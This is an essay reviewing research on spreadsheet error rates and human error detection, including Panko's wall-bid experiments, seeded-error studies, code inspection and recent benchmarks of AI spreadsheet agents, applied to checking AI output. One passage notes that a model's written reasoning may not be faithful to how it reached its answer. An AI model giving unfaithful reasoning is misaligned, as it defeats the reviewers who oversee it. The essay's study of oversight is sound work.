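# Checking AI work step by step: what spreadsheet error studies show about human review

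## Spreadsheets, AI reasoning and the problem of checking

AI systems now write reports, budgets and code long enough to take real effort to read, and the person who asked for the work has to decide whether it is right. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports on a US survey of 1,503 people from May 2025. Of those who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they did it at least sometimes. A quarter compared the output with other sources, such as a search engine. About one in nine checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they already knew. Kelley and colleagues see a danger in this last habit, because an output whose only errors are hard to spot will not look suspicious. Some respondents wanted to know how they were supposed to check.

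A common proposal for checking AI work is decomposition, which means splitting the work into steps that someone can inspect one by one. A step here is one stated operation with named inputs and a visible result. Decomposition is appealing because almost anyone can verify that three eight-hour days make 24 hours, while a long forecast is almost impossible to verify from its last figure alone. Experiments on whether this helps people catch more errors in AI output are recent and mostly small. Spreadsheets offer older evidence because they already divide calculations into small, visible steps, and since the 1980s researchers have measured how often people make errors in them and how often reviewers notice.

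### The wall bid

A spreadsheet is a grid of cells. A cell holds either something a person typed in, such as a number or a label, or a formula that computes a value from other cells. If cell B2 contains a length and B3 a height, the formula =B2*B3 displays their product and updates it when either number changes. Formulas can also use the results of other formulas. A chain of cells in which each result feeds the next is called a cascade, and the figure at its end, usually the only one people act on, is called the bottom line.

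The running example comes from Panko (1996), in *Hitting the Wall*. Raymond Panko, a professor of business at the University of Hawaii, wanted a task so plain that nobody could blame the errors on difficulty or on a lack of accounting knowledge. He gave 72 business undergraduates 45 minutes to build a spreadsheet for a bid on a wall, with lava rock and brick as the two options. A crew of two will build the wall in three eight-hour days. Wages are $10 per hour per person, plus 20% for fringe benefits. The wall is 20 feet long, 6 feet tall and 2 feet thick, brick costs $2 per cubic foot, and the bid must add a profit margin of 30% to the expected cost. The brick bid works out like this:

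| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per person | 3 days × 8 hours | 24 |
| Crew hours | 24 × 2 people | 48 |
| Pay | 48 × $10 | $480 |
| Fringe benefits | 20% of $480 | $96 |
| Labour cost | $480 + $96 | $576 |
| Wall volume | 20 × 6 × 2 feet | 240 cubic feet |
| Brick cost | 240 × $2 | $480 |
| Total cost | $576 + $480 | $1,056 |
| Markup | 30% of $1,056 | $316.80 |
| Bid | $1,056 + $316.80 | $1,372.80 |

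Panko's model solution rounds this to $1,373. The labour and materials cascades both feed into the total cost, so an error in either one affects the bid. The students' most common mistake was forgetting that the crew has two members. This mistake reduces the labour cost to $288, and the later cells, though their arithmetic is correct, use that wrong figure to produce a total of $768 and a bid of $998.40.

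The problem is small, but it has other traps. The figure $480 appears twice, once as pay and once as the cost of brick. If a formula adds the pay cell to the labour cost instead of the brick cell, the total is still $1,056, and the mistake stays hidden until somebody changes the wage. The word "margin" is also ambiguous. Many accountants use it for profit as a share of the price, which would make the bid about $1,509. The instruction is to add 30% to cost, so $1,373 is right, but a reviewer has to reread the task to confirm that.

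The same bid also fits in one cell, as =(2*3*8*10*1.2+20*6*2*2)*1.3. The answer is identical, but there are no intermediate results to check. A spreadsheet therefore lets people split a calculation into steps but does not ensure that they do, and Panko's students often packed several quantities into a single cell.

### From cells to AI reasoning

A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes out before or alongside its answer. A model working on the brick bid might write that the crew works 48 hours, that their pay is $480, that benefits bring labour to $576, and so on down to the bid. Each line uses the result of an earlier one, so the chain of thought is also a cascade.

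An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions on files or programs, and its record of actions is structured similarly. When an agent works in a spreadsheet, this record is nearly the same as the spreadsheet itself, because the agent's actions are formulas and values in cells. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) presents PISTA, an Excel add-in built on this basis. PISTA pauses whenever the agent changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that later steps depend on. It then shows the user an explanation, the formula, the cells the formula reads from and the cells it fills.

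Spreadsheets resemble AI reasoning only in part. A cell's value comes from its formula, but a model may have reached its answer by a different route from the one in its chain of thought. Written reasoning is called faithful when it reflects what actually produced the answer, and a reader cannot establish faithfulness by checking the arithmetic. Correcting one line of the reasoning also doesn't update later lines, whereas correcting a cell updates the cells that depend on it. Applying spreadsheet findings to AI reasoning is therefore an inference, and it is safer for formulas written by an agent than for a written argument.

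Grossman, Chen and Datuashvili (2026), in *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements*, gave the wall problem to Excel AI, a ChatGPT extension, which they ran on the now dated GPT-4o. The first attempt produced the right bids as numbers without formulas. After they accepted the tool's offer of a "dynamic" version, it generated a clean working model with a brick bid of $1,372.80. A second run with a slightly different prompt produced a file in which some formulas were correct, some were wrong and some were missing. Even the working model had coarser steps than Panko's. One of its formulas multiplied crew, hours, days, wage and benefits together, while his layout puts hours, pay and benefits in separate cells.

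Grossman and colleagues use the term "the problem of confidence" for the user's difficulty in knowing how to trust a spreadsheet that someone or something else made. They could confirm their own results quickly because they already had correct spreadsheets to test against, and because the spreadsheets were small enough for one person to examine in a minute or two. Someone with a large new problem has neither advantage. Better AI models make the difficulty matter less often but do not remove it. In mid-2025, Thorne tried about twenty models on a version of the wall problem priced in pounds, and sixteen gave the right bid (*Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, 2025). A user who saw only one of those answers still could not tell whether it was right.

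### Counting errors against a known total

In ordinary work, nobody knows how many errors a document contains, so a reviewer who reports three may have found all of them or only a tenth. Spreadsheet researchers avoided this problem in two ways, both of which make their studies unusually useful here.

One way to count the errors people make is to set a problem with a known answer. Panko compared each student's spreadsheet with the model solution and, where the bottom line was wrong, corrected the errors until it was right. The count is probably slightly low, since a mistake like the swapped $480 doesn't change the bottom line.

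The other method is to plant errors, or "seeded errors", in a piece of work. The experimenter knows how many there are and can therefore calculate the detection rate, the share that reviewers find. Panko describes two such experiments by Dennis Galletta and colleagues, one with 30 accountants and 30 business students and the other with 113 business students, in which reviewers missed about half of the errors. The method's weakness is that planted errors may differ from the ones people make by accident. It also provides little information about false alarms, the correct items that a reviewer marks as wrong, unless the experimenter counts those too.

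A recent study that used the method on AI reviewers has both limits. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and found that the best single system caught 71 and the worst 30. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and notes that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers.

Field evidence cannot establish what share of errors reviewers catch, because the total number of errors is unknown. Panko cites an audit in which three people checked 3,856 cells of a working company spreadsheet, and notes that they could have missed some errors. Publicly reported failures are an even more selective sample. Thorne and Collins (2026), in *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, classified 121 reported incidents from 1995 to 2026 and attributed 71 to faulty formulas, data entry or data handling. In one, a missing minus sign turned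 a $1.3 billion loss at Fidelity's Magellan fund into a gain. Such cases show that simple errors in visible cells can get past large institutions, but not how often, because errors caught in time never made the news.

Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, argues that spreadsheet errors are ordinary human error, with rates close to those in programming and other work of similar complexity. If so, the controlled findings on spreadsheet reviewers should apply to AI output better than the findings on spreadsheet authors, because the reviewer is still a person with the same limits of attention, while an AI author may make different mistakes.

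### Co-audit and what came of it

*Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Microsoft Research, made an early explicit link between checking spreadsheets and checking AI output. It describes work with a generative model as a cycle in which the user writes a prompt, the model returns a response, and the user audits it. The user may then accept the response, find a mistake, or realise that the request itself was wrong. The paper uses "co-audit" to mean any tool-assisted way of doing this audit. Gordon and colleagues thought the need for co-audit would grow because responses were becoming more complex and because AI mistakes follow different patterns from human ones, which makes it less useful to know where people usually slip.

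The paper's case study covers two spreadsheet tools that rely on decomposition. One takes a request such as "calculate average monthly sales", has a model write the code, and translates the code back into short, editable steps in plain language. Here the steps are to create a column for the monthly average and then divide the sales column by 12. A reader can quickly see what the program does, but the steps don't show whether the sales column holds yearly totals, which it must for 12 to be correct. The other tool, ColDeco, splits a generated calculation into helper columns that show intermediate results, and groups rows that behave alike so that odd cases stand out. In the paper's example, which builds initials from people's names, the grouping reveals a set of rows where the program wrongly returns a missing value.

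Gordon and colleagues drew their design principles from discussions at and after an internal workshop, and warned that users might come to rely too heavily on the checking tool itself. Sarkar, one of the group, later argued in *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot* (2024) that losing the habit of critical thinking as people delegate more to AI is a greater risk in spreadsheet work than wrong outputs. Sarkar's prototype therefore attaches short critiques to the AI's suggestions to prompt users to weigh those suggestions.

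Later tools show users the steps before or during the work. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) tested a mode in which a spreadsheet agent asks clarifying questions and then proposes a plan of at most seven one-sentence steps. The 24 participants preferred it on most measures, and Microsoft has since released a plan mode in Excel Copilot. But the finished workbooks differed little from those made without a plan, and only ten participants changed anything in the first plan they saw. The tasks, such as making a personal budget or choosing a film, had no single right answer, so the study provides little evidence about catching errors.

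PISTA is more directly relevant. Its 16 users noticed 2.12 problems per session, compared with 1.75 when they used an ordinary agent, and they explained more fully what the agent had done. They completed about the same share of the task (53% against 50%). Sabouri and colleagues conclude that taking part in each step lets people catch errors that a review at the end would miss. That may be right, but the difference in problems noticed is small for a study of this size, and there is no figure for how many problems there were to find. One participant's remark also suggests the opposite effect, because this person trusted the stepwise tool more and "didn't feel the need to be as thorough".

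### Two questions

Research on co-audit has produced plausible tools but few detection rates, while the spreadsheet experiments measured detection rates on work that people wrote. Together they bear on whether splitting work into steps helps reviewers find more of its errors, and on which errors reviewers miss even when they can see every step. Litvak's test gives a reason to treat the second question separately. Between them, the AI systems caught 93 of the 100 planted errors. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper and left no faulty statement to find.

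The answers matter for training models as well as for using them. Process supervision trains a model on judgements of each step in its reasoning, not just the final answer. When people supply those judgements, errors they regularly miss would enter the training data labelled as correct.

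## How often errors are made, and how they add up

Spreadsheet researchers measure how common errors are with the cell error rate, the share of a spreadsheet's cells that contain an error. They usually count only the cells where a mistake starts, so a student who forgets the wall crew's second member has made one error, however many later figures come out wrong. Some recent tests of AI systems instead count every cell that displays a wrong number, which makes their reported error rates much higher.

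Panko's 2016 review gives the broadest average. In 14 laboratory experiments, 967 people working alone built spreadsheets for a variety of tasks and made errors in 3.9% of cells, or about one in 26. Programmers do about as well, with errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines across four large collections of inspected code. The highest rate came from 2.5 million lines at AT&T. Panko puts the error rate for simple but nontrivial mental work in general, such as writing and calculating, at 1% to 5% of actions.

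*Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) lists many of the experiments, which did not all measure the same thing. The highest rate, 21%, comes from a study that looked only at formula cells and counted mistakes before people could correct them. Another study found 7% to 17%, but only in cells that linked one worksheet to another. For whole, finished spreadsheets built by people working alone, the listed rates run from 1.1% to 5.6%.

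Experience may reduce errors, but it doesn't eliminate them. Panko and Sprague gave the wall problem to undergraduates, to MBA students with little spreadsheet experience and to MBA students with at least 250 hours of it. The first two groups made errors in 2.2% and 2.1% of cells, and the experienced group in 1.1%. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 17 people in the experienced group, the study could easily have missed a real one. Working together made a bigger difference in another experiment, where people working alone made errors in 4.6% of cells and groups of three in 1.0%.

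### The wall-bid experiment

Panko's 1996 experiment shows how a low error rate per cell can still leave many spreadsheets with errors. His 72 students worked on the wall problem at home, unsupervised. Ten others did it in a laboratory, and three of them got it wrong, so the setting probably made little difference. Most students found the problem easy, and those who made errors rated it no harder than those who didn't.

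Of the 72 models, 27 (38%) had a wrong bottom line, yet Panko counted only 30 errors. He divided these by 1,800 cells, or 25 cells in his model solution for each of 72 students, to get a cell error rate of 1.7%. He used the model solution's size because students who packed several quantities into one formula had fewer cells. Dividing by the cells they actually used would have given a higher rate.

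Seventeen of the 30 errors were omissions, where the student left out something the problem required, and eleven of those were the forgotten crew member. The other 13 were logic errors, such as a wrong formula. Panko counted no typing slips, although he allowed that some of the logic errors might have started as slips. Apart from the crew size error, five different mistakes occurred twice and nine occurred once, so extra care with the trickiest cells would not have prevented most of them.

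The wording of the problem partly explains the large share of omissions. It states the crew size, the number of days and the length of the day in two short sentences, and Panko later wrote that this had overloaded people's memory. In an experiment he ran with a different task, 31% of errors were omissions.

Panko then gave most of the students 20 minutes of instruction on finding errors and returned their models without telling them whether the models contained any. Of the 19 participants with faulty models, three fixed their model, twelve changed nothing, and the other four made changes but still had the wrong answer. One of those four started with two errors and finished with three. No student with a correct model changed it.

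That is worse than the result for other people's spreadsheets, in which people found about half of the planted errors. Panko had expected this for two reasons. The thinking that led someone into an error may also stop them from seeing it later, and the students' own models were harder to read than the tidy ones experimenters prepare. His experiment cannot separate these two effects. It was also small, and all of the spreadsheet authors were students.

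### From one step to a whole calculation

The jump from 1.7% of cells to 38% of models follows from simple probability. Suppose each step has a chance *e* of containing an error. The chance that one step is right is then 1 − *e*. If errors in different steps are independent, the chance that all *n* steps are right is (1 − *e*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *e*)^*n*. The chance of at least one error is whatever remains:

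P = 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

Panko took the formula from a 1955 paper by Lorge and Solomon on how groups solve puzzles. It gives these results:

| Steps | Chance of at least one error at 1% per step | Chance of at least one error at 5% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 64.2% |
| 25 | 22.2% | 72.3% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 99.4% |

With a 1% error rate per cell, the formula gives about a 10% chance of an error in a cascade of ten cells and 18% in a cascade of twenty. Panko's 1996 paper wrongly describes an error as almost certain at those lengths. The chance doesn't reach 99% until there are 459 cells. His 2016 paper plots curves for 25 and 100 cells, which is a fairer way to show how errors add up, because business spreadsheets often have hundreds or thousands of formulas.

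The mistake doesn't affect his broader argument about large spreadsheets. A model with 1,000 cells and a cell error rate between 1% and 5% would contain 10 to 50 errors on average. By the same formula, for 100 steps to be entirely right 95% of the time, the error rate per step has to be about 0.05%, or one step in 2,000, which is far below any rate in Panko's list of experiments.

People seem to have little sense of how errors add up. In an experiment by Panko and Featherman, the typical participant put the chance of having made an error in a spreadsheet at 10%, but 86% had made one. Someone who remembers getting nearly every cell right may reasonably feel confident and still be wrong about the result.

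If errors are independent, an error rate of 30 in 1,800 cells gives a 25-cell model of the wall bid a 34% chance of being faulty. Panko observed 38%, or 27 of 72 models. Because the error rate comes from the same 72 models, the comparison tests only whether the errors were spread among them as independence implies. If a few careless students had made most of the mistakes, far fewer than 27 models would have been faulty. The formula predicts about 25, so the students' errors behaved roughly as if they were independent.

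The formula also assumes that every cell has the same error rate, which was not true here. Eleven of 72 students (15%) forgot the crew size, while the error rate in the other cells was about 1%. But allowing for this difference only raises the prediction from 34% to 35%.

Assuming that errors are independent is a bigger problem in larger spreadsheets. People usually write a formula once and copy it, so one mistake can appear in hundreds of cells. Grossman and colleagues found a small example when they asked Excel AI for a model of a month's apple purchases. The formula should have multiplied the price by the number of apples, but it was one column off and multiplied the number of apples by the day's spending. The same formula ran down thirty rows. The total came to about $1,352, although the tool's own figures add up to about $160. The formula gave 29 wrong results and was right on two days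 only because a single apple was bought on each. A reviewer has just one mistake to find, however, so *n* should be the number of separately written formulas, as it is in Panko's 2016 paper.

Errors can also cluster because some parts of a job are harder, or because one person misunderstood something and repeated the mistake. The audit of 3,856 cells mentioned earlier found 45 errors, all in five of the spreadsheet's 19 modules. If those errors had been spread at random across modules of similar size, about 17 modules would have had at least one. When errors cluster like this, fewer results are wrong than the formula predicts, but each wrong result contains more errors.

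Finally, the formula assumes that every error changes the bottom-line figure. Some don't, like the swapped $480 in the wall bid, and others may cancel each other out. I would therefore read the table as a rough guide to how risk grows with length. It is least reliable for big models with many copied formulas.

### What auditors found in working spreadsheets

Laboratory spreadsheets are small, so it makes sense to look at real ones too. In Panko's 2016 review, intensive inspections found errors in 94% of 85 working spreadsheets. These inspections took several days per spreadsheet, and commercial auditing firms did most of them.

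An earlier count, in Panko's 2000 paper, found errors in only 24% of 367 spreadsheets. The figure is low mostly because British tax inspectors checked 273 of them and recorded an error only if it was large enough to demand an extra tax payment. They found such errors in 11%. Among the 54 spreadsheets audited in 1997 or later, the share with errors was 91%. Panko argues that the older audits used methods unlikely to catch most errors, which is plausible, but the auditors' choice of what to count clearly mattered too.

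In *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008) examined each source for these field figures, using an earlier version of Panko's table. That version covered 88 spreadsheets, 94% of which had errors, and gave an average cell error rate of 5.2%. Of its seven sources, three were unpublished, and most gave little or no information about what counted as an error or how the auditors had searched for errors.

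Their most serious objection concerns a study by Lawrence and Lee, which supplied 30 of the 43 spreadsheets behind the 5.2% average. Lawrence and Lee reported that auditors raised "issues" about 6.9% of the unique formulas in a model, but did not report how many of these issues were errors. The auditors also examined first versions, which the developers then revised six times on average. Panko's table uses the 6.9% as the cell error rate of finished spreadsheets.

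Excluding this source leaves 13 spreadsheets with a mean cell error rate of about 1.3%, a quarter of the published figure. The share of spreadsheets with errors falls only from 94% to about 91%. Most of the remaining data comes from two accounting firms, Coopers and Lybrand and KPMG, which reported only large or "major" errors. Companies may also be more likely to pay for an audit of a spreadsheet they already distrust, which would raise the share with errors.

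Definitions matter just as much within a single audit. Clermont and colleagues examined three large workbooks with 60,446 cells and marked 1,832 cells (3%) as errors. Only 241 of these (0.4% of all cells) were quantitative errors, which produce a wrong number. The rest were risky practices that had not yet caused trouble but could later.

Powell and colleagues also warn against using laboratory error rates to estimate the rate in working spreadsheets. A team may build a working spreadsheet over months and then use it repeatedly, which gives people many chances to notice mistakes and to add new ones. An experiment usually involves one person and a small problem, and nobody uses the result. They conclude that no reliable error rate exists for working spreadsheets, although no study of such spreadsheets has found errors to be rare or harmless.

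I find this criticism convincing, but only for the cell error rate. The claim that most large working spreadsheets contain errors is well supported by both the audits and the arithmetic of compounding, but the claim that about 5% of their cells are wrong is not. The laboratory average of 3.9% is more reliable because the experimenters knew the right answers, though it describes people doing short tasks under artificial conditions.

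### Error rates in AI work

The main measurements from 2026 are scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. Some scores give the share of cells or checks that were right, which is close to a per-step measure. Others give the share of whole tasks completed without a mistake. As the wall bid shows, this second share can be low even when the first is high.

Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) comes closest to measuring an error rate per step. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, asked agents to build financial models that would each take an expert at least five hours. In one version, the agents started from an empty workbook, and formulas and numbers were graded separately. A formula passed if it pointed to the right inputs, and a number passed if it matched the expert's answer. In the October 2026 results, the top-ranked model, Claude Fable 5.1, passed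 89% of the formula checks but only 64% of the number checks.

The gap between 89% and 64% arises because one wrong input can make many later number checks fail. Fable 5.1 scored 70% on models for valuing a company or planning a buyout, which Vals AI describes as one long chain of linked calculations. It scored 87% on summaries of company data, where a mistake tends not to affect other figures.

The 11% of formula checks that Fable 5.1 failed is therefore the closest figure here to a step error rate. It is higher than the 3.9% for people in experiments, but this is weak evidence about who makes more errors, because the financial models were much harder than the laboratory tasks. Experts also chose which checks to include in the marking scheme, and a check may not correspond to one cell.

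Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpreadsheetBench 2*, report scores per cell and per task for the same work, which makes the effect of task length easier to see. The best model they tested in June was Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. When filling in fairly simple templates, it got 92% of the required cells right on average, but only 53% of the tasks entirely right. On larger financial models, it got 90% of the cells and 34% of the tasks right. The scoring compares cell values, so errors caused by earlier errors count in full.

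These results also show that AI errors can be far from independent. The average template task required changes to about 66 cells. If 8% of those cells had been wrong at random, fewer than one task in a hundred would have been perfect. The model completed more than half of the tasks perfectly, so its wrong cells must have been concentrated in a minority of tasks, as one would expect if an early mistake spoils everything after it.

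In one failure, Claude Opus 4.6 had to fill in the gaps in a model of a bank. Its formulas were textbook-correct, but their cell references did not match the workbook's layout, and only 4% of the cells came out right. The underlying problem was that it had misread which row held what, though a reviewer who saw that 96% of the values were wrong might think the work was hopeless.

If errors were independent, an error rate of about 1% per cell would produce a 53% success rate over 66 cells. That error rate is close to the one for Panko's students. The calculation is only an illustration, because the tasks differ in size and many cells probably share a copied formula, so the true rate per separately written formula could be much higher.

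Something similar may happen outside spreadsheets. Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville, quoted in ITPro's *‘LLMs are unreliable delegates’*, found that AI systems editing documents make "sparse but severe errors" that compound over long interactions. If the errors are sparse, a reader could check many sound passages before reaching a bad one.

An AI system can also get a task right once and wrong the next time. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) reports results for 80 questions about real spreadsheets and documents, with five attempts at each. The best model in August, Claude Opus 5, was right on all five attempts for 54% of the questions. This is a strict, per-task figure. If failures were purely random, a model would need to be right on about 88% of single attempts to reach it. Some questions are harder than others, so the actual single-attempt average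 could be lower. That average is the relevant figure for someone with one answer in hand. The five-attempt figure is more useful for judging whether a task that went well last month can go unchecked this month.

*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) is another benchmark that tests AI models on existing workbooks. It contains 70 requests from professionals, such as finding which tenancies will soon change rent, with an average of about eleven marking criteria each. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, met every criterion in 38.3% of attempts. This rate is also per task, and it covers reading spreadsheets, not building them. The professionals started from kinds of work where AI models had already failed them, so the success rate for everyday requests is probably higher.

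Garre and colleagues looked closely at four of the failures, and in two of them everything the agent listed was correct. GPT-6 Astra, for example, had to find the codes in a medical form that identify housebound patients. It gave three codes with the right values and left out five others. Someone checking that answer line by line would have found no error.

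## How many errors reviewers find

Panko puts the average detection rate at about 60% across nine spreadsheet experiments with more than 1,000 participants, so reviewers would miss many of these errors. People write 95% to 99% of formulas correctly but are far less reliable at finding wrong ones.

A spreadsheet with 100 separately written cells and an error rate of 2% per cell has an 87% chance of containing at least one error. If a reviewer finds 60% of the errors and corrects them without adding new ones, the chance falls only to 55%.

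### How a seeded-error experiment works

An experimenter might plant four errors in the wall bid by leaving out the second crew member, entering the wrong rate of 12% for fringe benefits, adding the wall's thickness instead of multiplying by it, and calculating the markup from the labour cost instead of the total. Reviewers then get copies without a list of the changes. A reviewer who marks three of the four cells has a detection rate of 75%. If ten reviewers together make 24 of the 40 possible correct marks, their average detection rate is 60%.

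A detection rate doesn't count false alarms, so a reviewer who marked every cell as wrong would score 100%. Suppose two reviewers each find three of the four errors in the 25-cell bid, but one also marks one correct cell as wrong and the other marks nine. Both have a detection rate of 75%, but three-quarters of the first reviewer's marks are right, compared with a quarter of the second's. False alarms waste time, and anyone who "corrects" a cell that was right adds an error.

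The method's other weakness is the choice of errors. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, trace seeding to a 1972 proposal by Mills for estimating how many errors remain in a program. If testers find six of ten planted errors and twelve accidental ones, the twelve are presumably about 60% of the accidental errors, so there were about 20 in total and about eight remain. This works only if planted and accidental errors are equally hard to find. Software engineers have made good estimates for easy errors but poor ones for hard errors, because people tend to plant mistakes that are simple to define.

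Aurigemma and Panko tested reviewers on accidental errors rather than planted ones. Students had earlier built spreadsheets projecting a company's income over two years, and 44 of these contained a total of 97 errors. Each reviewer received one spreadsheet, knowing only that it might or might not be correct, and had to identify any wrong cell, describe the error and explain how to fix it. The reviewers found 54 of the 97 errors, or 56%. This is close to the results with planted errors, which suggests that planting alone does not explain those results, though students both built and reviewed the spreadsheets.

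### From one-third to two-thirds

The 60% average comes from a wide range of results. Galletta, Abraham and colleagues (1993), in *An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance*, planted up to two errors in each of six small spreadsheets. Accountants and business students found about 55% of the errors, although these were simple and conspicuous. In Galletta's later experiment, participants found about 50%. No one found every error in either experiment.

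Powell and colleagues list a higher result from a 2006 experiment by Howe and Simkin, whose participants found 67% of the errors, and a lower one from Panko and Halverson, whose participants found about a third when working alone. In a 2004 experiment, Anderson planted 15 errors in an extended version of one of Galletta's spreadsheets, and 65 people with an average of nearly seven years' spreadsheet experience found 37% of them.

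These differences probably come more from the errors than from the reviewers. The errors in Anderson's study included a date that would fail in the year 2000 and a number stored as text, which looks normal on the screen. An experimenter can raise or lower the average by planting easier or harder errors, so 60% is not a fixed rate for human reviewers.

Results for program code vary too. Panko's 2016 review reports that a single inspector finds 20% to 40% of errors, but *Thinking is Bad* (2008) reports 40% to 60%. These ranges are too far apart to safely conclude that spreadsheets are easier to check than code. According to *Thinking is Bad*, proofreaders catch about 85% to 95% of misspellings that don't form a word, but only about 70% of those that form a different word, such as "love" for "live".

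All of these reviewers were checking someone else's work. Panko's wall-bid students did considerably worse when checking their own, and only three in 19 repaired their faulty models.

### Sixty students and eight errors

Panko (1999), *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, reports the most useful experiment for judging whether extra reviewers help. Panko planted eight errors in a simple spreadsheet based on Galletta's task and gave it to 60 undergraduates studying information systems. They first inspected it alone, then met in 20 groups of three to inspect it again.

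Working alone, the students found 63% of the errors, or about five of the eight. The groups of three reported 83%, or between six and seven. The groups found no new errors when they met, and one left out an error that a member had found earlier. Merging the three members' lists would therefore have worked as well, although the meetings may have helped sort real errors from false alarms.

Time also seems to have mattered. Panko required the students to work alone for the full 45 minutes. *Compliance-Appropriate Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2006) adds a result missing from the original paper. Another group of students, who could stop when they felt they had done all they could, stopped after 32 minutes on average and found 52% of the errors. Panko does not describe how he assigned students to the two conditions, so part of the 11-point difference may come from differences between the two groups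 of students. Still, the result suggests that reviewers are poor judges of when to stop.

### Why three reviewers didn't find 95%

If three reviewers each miss 37% of the errors independently, all three will miss 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37, or about 5%, of them. Together they should find 95%. Panko's groups found 83%, so they missed 17%, more than three times the predicted share.

Errors lost in the meeting explain almost none of the gap. The 20 groups had 160 chances to report an error (eight each), and the one lost error is less than 1% of that. Differences in skill don't explain the gap either if the groups were mixed at random, because the calculation already accounts for how a weak reviewer lowers both the individual average and the group result. If similar students ended up together, some groups would have had three weak reviewers, which would explain part of the gap.

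The likeliest explanation is that some errors are hard for everyone. When one reviewer misses an error because it is hard to see, the next reviewer will probably miss it too, so their misses aren't independent. A made-up example with two kinds of error reproduces both of Panko's figures:

| Errors | Number | Chance that one reviewer finds each | Chance that at least one of three finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
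| Easy | 4 | 96% | over 99.9% |
| Hard | 4 | 30% | 66% |
| All eight | 8 | 63% | 83% |

Reviewers don't find either easy or hard errors at the average rate of 63%. A reviewer who did well on this spreadsheet could miss 70% of the errors in one with only hard errors. The two averages also don't determine how many errors were hard. Five errors with an 87% chance of detection and three with a 23% chance would give the same averages of 63% and 83%.

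Adding reviewers helps less than the simple calculation implies. The calculation predicts that six independent reviewers will miss almost nothing, but in the example they would miss about 6% of the errors. After three reviews, nearly all the remaining errors are hard to find, so a fourth reviewer can expect to find 30% of them, not 63%. For the same reason, the reviewer's job is harder when the author has already removed the obvious mistakes.

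Anderson's experiment shows that real errors can differ this much. The share of individual reviewers who found each of his 15 errors ranged from 2% to 58%. Three people with those detection rates, working independently and combining their findings, would catch about 66% of the errors. They would catch 75% if every error had the average detection rate of 37%. It would take about 35 people to have an even chance of catching the hardest error. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) describes an experiment on program code by Johnson and Tjahjono. Individuals found 23% of the planted errors and groups of three found 44%, again short of the 54% expected if misses were independent.

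Pooling is still worthwhile. In Panko's experiment, it reduced the share of missed errors from 37% to 17%, and detection improved most for the hardest types of error. In the 100-cell spreadsheet, detecting 83% of errors would leave a 29% chance that an error remains, compared with 55% after a single review that detects 60%. Pooling also helped AI reviewers in Litvak's test. Together the systems caught far more of the planted errors than the best one did alone, but again some errors got past every reviewer.

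False alarms limit the benefit of adding reviewers, because a group that accepts every finding also accepts the mistaken ones. If each reviewer wrongly marks 5% of correct cells, three independent reviewers will together mark about 14%. Requiring two of the three to agree would reduce this to under 1%. In the two-kinds example, however, the same rule would cut the detection rate for hard errors from 66% to 22%, which is lower than for a single reviewer. It is therefore better to investigate every finding, and ask whoever reported it to explain what is wrong, than to vote on which ones to investigate.

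### Fagan inspection

Software companies had trouble with unreliable reviewers before spreadsheets were common. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM published a method for inspecting program code in teams, and Panko argues that spreadsheet users should adopt it. The team first meets to go through the code line by line, so that everyone understands what each part is for. The inspectors then study the code alone. Originally they did this only to understand it, but over time they came to find most errors at this stage. They meet again to agree on which reported errors are real and how serious each one is, but they don't discuss how to fix them. The author corrects the errors afterwards, and somebody checks the corrections.

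The method also sets strict limits. Teams usually have three to eight members. According to Panko's 2016 review, individual inspection should last no more than about an hour at a time and cover about 100 lines an hour, because people find fewer errors when they are tired or hurried. His earlier papers allow up to two hours and 200 lines an hour. A long program must therefore be divided into modules. Even under these conditions, a round of team inspection typically finds 60% to 80% of the errors, and companies rely on later tests to find more.

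Panko's evidence for the speed limit comes from companies' inspection records. In one set, from Russell, inspectors who covered 150 lines an hour found errors in 3.7% of lines, compared with 1.5% at 450 lines an hour and 0.8% at 750. These rates all work out to about six errors an hour, so reading five times as fast let inspectors cover more code but did not help them find more errors in the time they had.

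Nobody knew how many errors the code contained, so these figures are not detection rates. Inspectors may also have read faster where the code was simple and had fewer errors to find. The same caution applies to Barnard and Price's report that inspectors found 72% more errors when modules were smaller. Their result is encouraging for decomposition, but it concerns how much a person reviews in one session, not whether a calculation is divided into visible steps.

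The evidence for large teams is weaker than Panko suggests. In another set of company records, teams of four found errors in 2.8% of lines and teams of three in 1.8%. But in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to inspections of a commercial program at Lucent Technologies. Over 18 months and 88 inspections, the number of reviewers did not significantly affect how many defects they found.

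That is surprising, since three people's combined lists should contain more errors than one person's. Perhaps people look less hard when they know others are looking too, or perhaps the amount of code and the number of errors varied so much that the experiment missed a real benefit. The finding doesn't contradict Panko's, because his students all had to work for the full 45 minutes before they met. But it does mean a company can't count on a larger team to find more errors.

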